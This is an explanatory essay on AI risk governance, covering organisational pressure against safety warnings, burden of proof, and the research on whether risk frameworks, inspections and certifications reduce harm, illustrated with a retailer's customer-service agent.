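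Before the Challenger disaster, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle below the temperature its booster rockets were designed for, because the rockets' rubber seals worked poorly in the cold. NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch and went ahead despite the warnings. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, so managers had come to treat the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

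Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure at Boeing for suppressing safety work on a new flight-control subsystem in the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people.

A manager who trusts a model because it already works well for other retailers is making the same argument Boeing made. A context entry in the safety case would at least require the manager to list the differences between those retailers and their own.

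The comparison with Challenger applies less well to the retailer. The retailer can suspend its agent within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a launched rocket, so it can take a doubter seriously with much less disruption. In some cases, no one at the retailer knows about the hazard. Nobody had suppressed a warning about gift cards, so the retailer needed a better hazard analysis rather than employees who were more willing to speak up.

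In another respect, the retailer's incentives are worse than NASA's. A lost shuttle is impossible to hide, and a lost airliner costs its manufacturer a great deal of money, but the retailer may never learn that an address was disclosed. The cost of delay is obvious. If the agent replaces 125 employees who each cost $4,000 a month, postponing the launch by a month costs $500,000, and the head of customer service has to explain that to the board.

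At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them not to report accidents, much as counting errors in performance reviews would.

#### Making criticism count

Appointing an official critic may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or others saw it as a formality. This is a problem for the courtroom model, since a colleague told to write the counter-case may not believe it. Access to evidence should help, because a colleague who finds three real misdirected gift cards has a sincere objection to raise. Critics also need protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

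Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department with expertise, and its internal stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. Kroll and colleagues report that the department then changed core assumptions in the model and that the bank kept taking more risk than it could bear. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. US guidance had recommended effective challenge since 2011, but a recommendation can't give a risk department the authority to overrule the business.

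No company can stop for every warning, and most warnings probably don't precede a disaster. Kroll and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand which concerns will be decisive. They draw on site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. A team that promises 99.9% availability has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If it exceeds the budget, it delays new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can often override the rule, but they have to explain why in a written review, which is meant to make overriding it unpleasant.

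The retailer could adopt a budget of five parcel thefts a month and freeze new features for the agent after the sixth. The risk manager could then point to the number instead of having to win an argument with a more senior colleague. A budget works badly for disclosures to violent pursuers, which are too rare for a monthly count to be useful. For these, the retailer needs a rule that keeps the feature off if there is a credible way it could lead to a disclosure.

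### The burden of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies with high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below a regulator's limits, as nuclear operators do. The alternative is to let a system run until a reviewer shows that it is dangerous.

Suppose the retailer will tolerate at most one successful impostor in 1,000 attempts. Under one rule, a reviewer makes 300 attempts and the agent launches unless one succeeds. Under the other, the agent launches only after the customer service team has shown 3,000 attempts without a success. If the attempts are independent, the two rules give these results:

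| Agent's true failure rate | Chance of launch if the reviewer must show danger | Chance of launch if the deployer must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (too high) | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 (well within the limit) | 97% | 74% |

An agent that fails twice as often as the retailer allows will launch more than half of the time if the reviewer has to show that it is dangerous, but almost never if the deployer has to show that it is safe. Under the second rule, however, a good agent fails the test about a quarter of the time. Blocking a good agent can also cause harm, for instance if the call-centre staff it would replace are easier to deceive.

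The deployer can usually produce the evidence more easily than an outside reviewer. It has the logs, the test environment and the money for 3,000 attempts, while the reviewer may have only a few weeks and whatever documents the deployer provides. If the reviewer has to produce the evidence, the deployer also has a reason not to look for hazards, because finding one could delay the launch.

The frameworks differ on who bears the burden of proof. NIST's framework leaves that choice to the organisation. The EU AI Act will put the burden on providers of high-risk systems, but for most of the uses in Annex III, providers will check their own compliance before selling the system. The US bank guidance treats validation before first use as normal practice inside a bank. Between a bank and its supervisor, the burden is mostly on the supervisor. It can't criticise the bank just for departing from the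 guidance, and must find a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

Wasil and colleagues are concerned with AI that could harm whole societies, and demanding the same proof for every office tool would be excessive. The retailer can set the burden of proof according to how severe the harm could be. An assistant that drafts replies for employees to edit can launch unless a reviewer finds a problem. The feature that reads out addresses should stay off until the customer service team has made the case that it is safe. That case will have to rest mainly on the code check in the account system, including what happens when the pursuer has the customer's old phone.

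## Evidence that the frameworks reduce harm

Researchers know a fair amount about whether companies use the frameworks, but much less about whether the frameworks make anyone safer. Following one takes a lot of staff time, which a retailer could otherwise spend on fixing its refund system. A retailer that wants proof before it launches an AI feature could ask for the same kind of proof that its risk framework works.

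Four kinds of evidence are easy to confuse:

| Kind of evidence | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Adoption | The retailer has a risk register, a named owner for the agent and perhaps a certificate |
| Quality of implementation | The register includes the misdirected gift cards, and the owner can really suspend the agent |
| Intermediate results | Staff notice a new fraud after two days instead of ten |
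| Harm | Fewer customers lose parcels, or they lose less |

Success on one row doesn't guarantee success on the next. Detecting a fraud after two days doesn't reduce harm if no one promptly stops the agent. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the framework, such as thieves moving on to another shop.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". With so little incident reporting and monitoring, outsiders can't easily tell how consistently companies apply the practices, let alone what the practices achieve. The new laws in the EU, South Korea and California are too recent to assess. Their November 2025 update adds that developers build and release models so quickly that safeguards are hard to evaluate under realistic conditions. Bengio and colleagues mainly cover general-purpose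 models and their developers, but the evidence on deployers isn't much better.

### Adoption surveys and New York's hiring law

Companies that sell AI governance products or advice pay for many of the adoption surveys. IBM sponsored the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. The report found that 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Of the organisations that had an AI model or application breached, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI.

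The finding that 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked access controls is strong evidence for the controls only if the share was much lower among organisations without one. If 95% of those also lacked them, the controls may make little difference, but if only 40% did, they look very valuable.

EY, which sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 975 senior executives in 2025. It reported that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were 34% more likely to have improved their revenue growth. But revenue growth doesn't measure harm, and the companies may have adopted more oversight because they were growing and could afford it.

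New York City's law on automated hiring tools let researchers check what companies do instead of asking them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

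The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or didn't have to publish one.

Findings of non-compliance also depend on who does the review. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case. In December 2025, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reported finding at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Even full compliance might not help applicants much, since the law doesn't require an employer to change a tool that does badly in its audit.

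### A simulated test of the NIST framework

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) studied the quality of implementation through simulation, without observing real companies. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four people at a lender: a senior executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the employee who owns the system. Each had to apply NIST's AI RMF to a loan refusal with weak reasons, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, or staff who had gradually come to rely too much on the system.

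The system was either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant that helps underwriters. Simons and Broniatowski generated five replies for each combination, 120 in all, and a language model scored them against a fixed rubric.

All 120 replies got full marks for understanding the role and for turning the framework into tasks that suited it. Scores diverged when the rubric asked whether this work would help the rest of the organisation:

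| Replies with full marks, out of 30 | Senior executive | Line executive | Middle manager | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other levels of the organisation could use the work | 30 | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| The work reached someone who could act, and the decision came back | 30 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| The work improved governance overall | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |

The type of system affected other scores:

| Replies with full marks, out of 60 | Loan-scoring model | Language-model assistant |
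|---|---|---|
| The framework fitted the system | 60 | 33 |
| The work improved governance overall | 27 | 30 |
| The work plausibly reduced risk | 17 | 5 |

Only 22 of the 120 replies earned full marks for reducing risk, which required a concrete way to make harm less likely or less severe. None of the 20 replies about overreliance on the assistant earned full marks. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that a loan-scoring model has obvious points of control, such as its scores and thresholds, while the risk from an assistant comes from how underwriters use it.

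The simulation is weak evidence for this explanation, plausible as it is. The rubric gives credit for work that reaches someone with authority, and the prompts put the executives in positions of authority, so the executives were almost certain to score higher. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reason better. The differences between roles are far too large to be chance, but they show only that GPT-5.5 writes different replies when it is prompted to play different roles. Real middle managers may do better than the simulated ones because they know whom to call, or worse because they are too busy to read the framework.

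Every simulated employee had the AI RMF to work from. The research included no replies from simulated employees without it, so there is no way to tell whether the framework helped. The research received funding from an institute that NIST supports, though the conclusions are unfavorable to NIST.

A company could easily check one implication of the simulation. The retailer could take the last 20 warnings that employees raised about the agent and count how many reached someone with the power to change it, and how many led to a change. If 15 of them got no further than a middle manager, a better risk register wouldn't help much.

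### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied real failures in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they kept those from 2020 to 2026 and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the reports for signs that the organisation had followed the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and EU data protection law.

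Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires in 77.1% of 480 incidents. Organisations discovered only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the rest to light. Of the 24, 87.5% counted as complying at least partly with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is probably the most valuable thing a company can introduce.

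That may be true, but most of this contrast comes from the way Mumtaz and colleagues classified the incidents. To decide whether an organisation had complied with Article 72, their software looked for words about monitoring and at how the problem came to light. An organisation that found its own problem was therefore more likely to be classified as compliant. The retailer would get much the same result if it recorded "monitoring in place" whenever its own staff discovered a theft, and then reported that monitoring was far more common in thefts discovered by staff. The statistical test they report rules out chance, but it can't correct for the way compliance was defined.

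The difference was smaller for NIST's framework. Alignment was moderate or high in 95.8% of the internally discovered incidents and 58.1% of the others. This measure also includes evidence of monitoring, so it partly has the same problem.

The 77.1% figure has its own problems. A reporter who writes about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice has little reason to mention the company's monitoring plan, so its absence from the article doesn't mean there was no plan. Mumtaz and colleagues accept this for data protection law, where they class 92.2% of the relevant incidents as lacking enough evidence. For Article 72, they mostly treat the same lack of information as non-compliance. Article 72's duty also doesn't apply yet, so none of these organisations could have broken it. At most, the study measures how often public reports mention something that resembles monitoring.

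The database contains only failures, a more basic problem that better coding wouldn't solve. Suppose one incident in six involves a company with good monitoring. That could be because half of all companies have good monitoring and it prevents 80% of their incidents, or because one company in six has it and it prevents nothing. The database would look the same in both cases, so researchers also need to know how many companies with and without good monitoring had no incident.

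One of the less prominent results may be more dependable, because journalists tend to report it when a system is withdrawn. In 57.5% of the incidents, the reports mentioned that the organisation had recalled, suspended or removed the system. But this usually happened after the harm and under outside pressure, so the figure is better evidence of whether companies can switch a system off than of whether they do so in time.

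### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

Researchers who study workplace safety have better data, because governments and insurers have counted injuries for decades. They also have something close to an experiment, in which California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Levine (2012) presented the results to Congress in testimony with the same title. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the improvement appeared to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

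Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims, which inspections don't affect in the same way as employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order improvements, so an inspection can make injuries seem to rise. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled after a few large plants were fined for poor record-keeping. Anyone who tests an AI framework would face the same problem, since under most frameworks companies are supposed to record more incidents.

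The word "randomized" in the study's title slightly overstates its design. In its review, which has the same title, the Department of Labor notes that the researchers didn't know the full list of firms from which the inspecting agency chose at random. They had to pick their own comparison firms, so the department classes the study as non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

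A later study of the federal programme used a proper lottery to select workplaces for inspection from 13,251 of the most hazardous. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen for inspection cut serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the following three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls the result suggestive.

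The 3% is probably an underestimate of the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never visited about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within a few years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. It also estimates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were expected to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This is some of the best evidence for tiering, provided that a company sorts its systems by the harm they could do.

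These studies support inspections by an agency that can order changes and issue fines. They also provide some evidence about the rules themselves because, as Levine points out, enforcing expensive and useless rules would have damaged firms without preventing injuries. The closest equivalent in AI would be a regulator inspecting companies under the EU AI Act. The studies are a poor guide to what happens when a company adopts NIST's framework and nobody checks compliance.

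### Certificates and the companies that choose them

ISO 45001 is much closer to ISO/IEC 42001. Both are certifiable management system standards, but ISO 45001 covers health and safety at work. Most of the research is on ISO 45001's predecessor, OHSAS 18001.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, used certification records from 1995 to 2016 and official injury data for US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this existing difference from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%.

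This method removes differences that stay constant over time, but not those that appear when a company gets certified. If a company hires a safety manager who fixes the machines and also applies for certification, the estimated effect of certification will include some of the benefit of the repairs.

In Spain the selection seems to have gone the other way. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate:

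| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, which were almost thirteen times as common in certified firms. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in industries with more accidents, where firms may feel more pressure to show that they take safety seriously. The survey covered one period and relied largely on interviews with managers, so it can't separate the certificate's effect from the danger of the work.

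A certificate that careful companies tend to have can help a customer choose between two suppliers, even if getting certified changes nothing. But a manager deciding whether to apply for one needs to know what it will change.

Selection alone can make a safety programme appear to work. US workplaces in a federal voluntary safety programme have injury rates far below their industry's average, but they need a below-average rate to join and stay in. In his testimony, Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, which in his example have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so the methods appear to have reduced injuries among members. To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to follow all 100 firms, including those that never qualified.

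The 20% estimate from the United States is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, but the effect on AI harm could easily be smaller. Employers know much more about what injures workers than the retailer knows about what its agent might do. Employers also pay part of the cost of injuries through insurance, while much of the harm from the retailer's agent falls on customers.

### Security certificates and insurance claims

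Organisations have been able to certify their information security under ISO/IEC 27001 for about two decades, and several researchers have studied how certification affects share prices. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, a thesis, found no benefit to finances or share prices, and suggests that this may be because most certificates cover only part of the organisation. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* covers 111 announcements and reports a positive reaction. Neither study measured how often attackers got in, so even if the second result is right, it shows only that investors liked the news.

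The evidence for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies basic security measures, measures something closer to harm. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister says insurance data prove that the scheme works, because organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim. However, The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations held the certificate, out of more than five million that could. Those organisations probably differ from the rest in many ways, and some of them would have made few claims anyway. The government's science and technology department, DSIT, commissioned a consultancy to evaluate the scheme, which is useful but doesn't remove this problem.

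*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy (2024)*, a review of 18 studies of real organisations, shows how such comparisons can mislead. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims that used a second form of identification paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. A second form of identification doesn't help anyone recover encrypted files, so the organisations that used it probably had other good habits, such as keeping back-ups. Researchers could test ISO/IEC 42001 in a similar way, by checking whether certified companies also have fewer problems that the standard couldn't affect. If they do, at least some of their good record is due to other characteristics of those companies.

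The review also found that results depend more on how well an organisation implements a safeguard than on whether it has one. In a Microsoft study, a second form of identification prevented 99% of break-ins to individual accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 safeguards across whole organisations, a second form of identification had the weakest link to fewer insurance claims, possibly because organisations leave gaps when they introduce it. The retailer has the same problem. It could truthfully tick "sends a code" on a form, but its agent still reads out addresses without requiring a code.

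*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* concludes that rules requiring specific safeguards are unlikely to reduce risk. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since California's inspectors reduced injuries partly by enforcing specific rules. A better conclusion might be that rules need someone to check how companies carry them out.

| Programme | Design | Effect | Did organisations choose to take part? |
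|---|---|---|---|
| California inspections | 409 workplaces chosen at random, 409 matched | 9.4% fewer injuries | No |
| US federal inspections | Lottery among 13,251 workplaces | 3% fewer serious injuries if chosen; 9% fewer per inspection in a later analysis | No |
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Matching, and changes over time | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses | Yes, and safer workplaces were more likely to |
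| OHSAS 18001, Spain | Survey of 5,147 firms | No clear reduction | Yes, and dangerous industries were more likely to |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Share prices or finances after certification | Mixed; no data on break-ins | Yes |
| Cyber Essentials | Comparison of insurance claims | 92% less likely to claim | Yes |

### Aviation and Waymo's crash comparison

There is surprisingly little evidence on aviation's safety management systems. These combine a safety policy, hazard reporting, risk assessment and internal checks, so they resemble ISO/IEC 42001. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reviewed the research in 2012 and found only a few good evaluations. It concluded that such systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but couldn't tell which elements matter most.

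Airlines are also hard to study because they tend to adopt these systems together, which leaves no comparison group. US airlines had to have one by 2018, but the US industry's safety team estimates that the risk of dying on a commercial flight had already fallen by 83% between 1998 and 2008, so the requirement can't explain that drop. Accidents are now so rare that even a very good new measure could take decades to show up in the figures.

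For AI, the clearest evidence on outcomes comes from driverless cars. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). The analysis includes a count of harm, a measure of use of the system, and a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, all of which most AI evidence lacks.

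Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. The cars operate in particular cities, and people don't report every minor crash to the police, so analysts have to adjust the human figures. But modest errors in those adjustments wouldn't eliminate a difference as large as 82%.

Even 270 million miles is too few to give strong evidence about fatal crashes, the rarest harm. If Waymo's cars had been in none, the 3/n rule would put their rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on US roads, so even a perfect record would put the upper limit only just below the average. The comparison also covers Waymo's whole system, including its sensors, software and choice of roads, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the company's safety management.

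The retailer could produce a small version of this by having testers try the same 300 cover stories on the agent and on the retailer's remaining call-centre staff, without warning the staff. If the staff give in 12 times and the agent three times, the retailer has some evidence that customers are safer with the agent, at least against those stories. The agent's three failures would just look bad without the staff's result for comparison.

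### A test that companies could run

A company that plans to introduce a safeguard everywhere can learn much more about how well it works by introducing it in stages, in a random order. Suppose the retailer runs its agent on 12 regional websites and estimates that sending a code before an address change will stop 15 thefts in 20. To test this estimate, it could run all 12 websites for a month without the code, then each month add the code to two of the remaining websites, chosen at random.

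After seven months, the retailer has 42 months of website operation without the code and 42 with it. At 20 thefts a month across all the websites, it should see about 70 thefts without the code and, if the code works as well as it hopes, about 18 with it. Because the order is random, the websites that got the code early shouldn't differ systematically from the others. The retailer should also compare websites within the same month, so that it doesn't mistake the end of the Christmas rush for an effect of the code.

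The retailer would have to watch for several problems:

- Thieves may switch to the websites that don't have the code yet. This makes the code look better than it is, so the retailer should check whether total thefts fall as well.
- The code may change what customers report, so the retailer should count thefts from delivery records and a sample of phone calls to customers, not from complaints.
- Staff who know which websites have the code may be readier to blame a missing parcel there on the carrier. Whoever classifies the cases shouldn't know.
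- Managers may be tempted to pick the most flattering measure afterwards, so they should write down the main one before they start.

The test works because the expected effect is large. If the code prevented only a tenth of thefts, the retailer would see about 70 without it and 63 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that small, the retailer would need a period with at least 1,500 thefts without the code and a similar period with it, which would take more than a decade. The effects of workplace inspections were about this size, which is why those studies needed hundreds or thousands of workplaces. Several retailers could run the same test and combine their results.

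This design is unsuitable for the most severe harm. The retailer shouldn't leave some customers exposed to violent former partners for six months for the sake of a cleaner comparison, and disclosures are too rare to compare anyway. It should introduce the code for reading out addresses everywhere at once. It can still measure intermediate results, for example by staging 20 break-in attempts and timing how long staff take to notice. Noticing sooner reduces harm only if someone then stops the agent, so the test should continue until someone does.

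Testing a whole framework is harder because it means comparing whole companies. Suppose 400 companies want help with ISO/IEC 42001, and an insurer can pay for 200. It could choose them by lottery and compare complaints and claims in both groups for three years. It would have to count every company it chose, including those that gave up before the audit, or it would repeat the mistake in Levine's example. Even then, companies that want help may benefit more than companies that a customer has forced to apply.

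Regulators could do something similar at little extra cost. Once the EU AI Act's postponed duties apply, they won't be able to inspect every high-risk AI system, so they will have to choose which ones. If they choose some at random within each tier, as the US agency did with dangerous workplaces, they will learn whether inspections prevent harm. They would need to start collecting data on harm before the duties apply, from sources that inspections won't affect, such as courts, insurers and consumer bodies.
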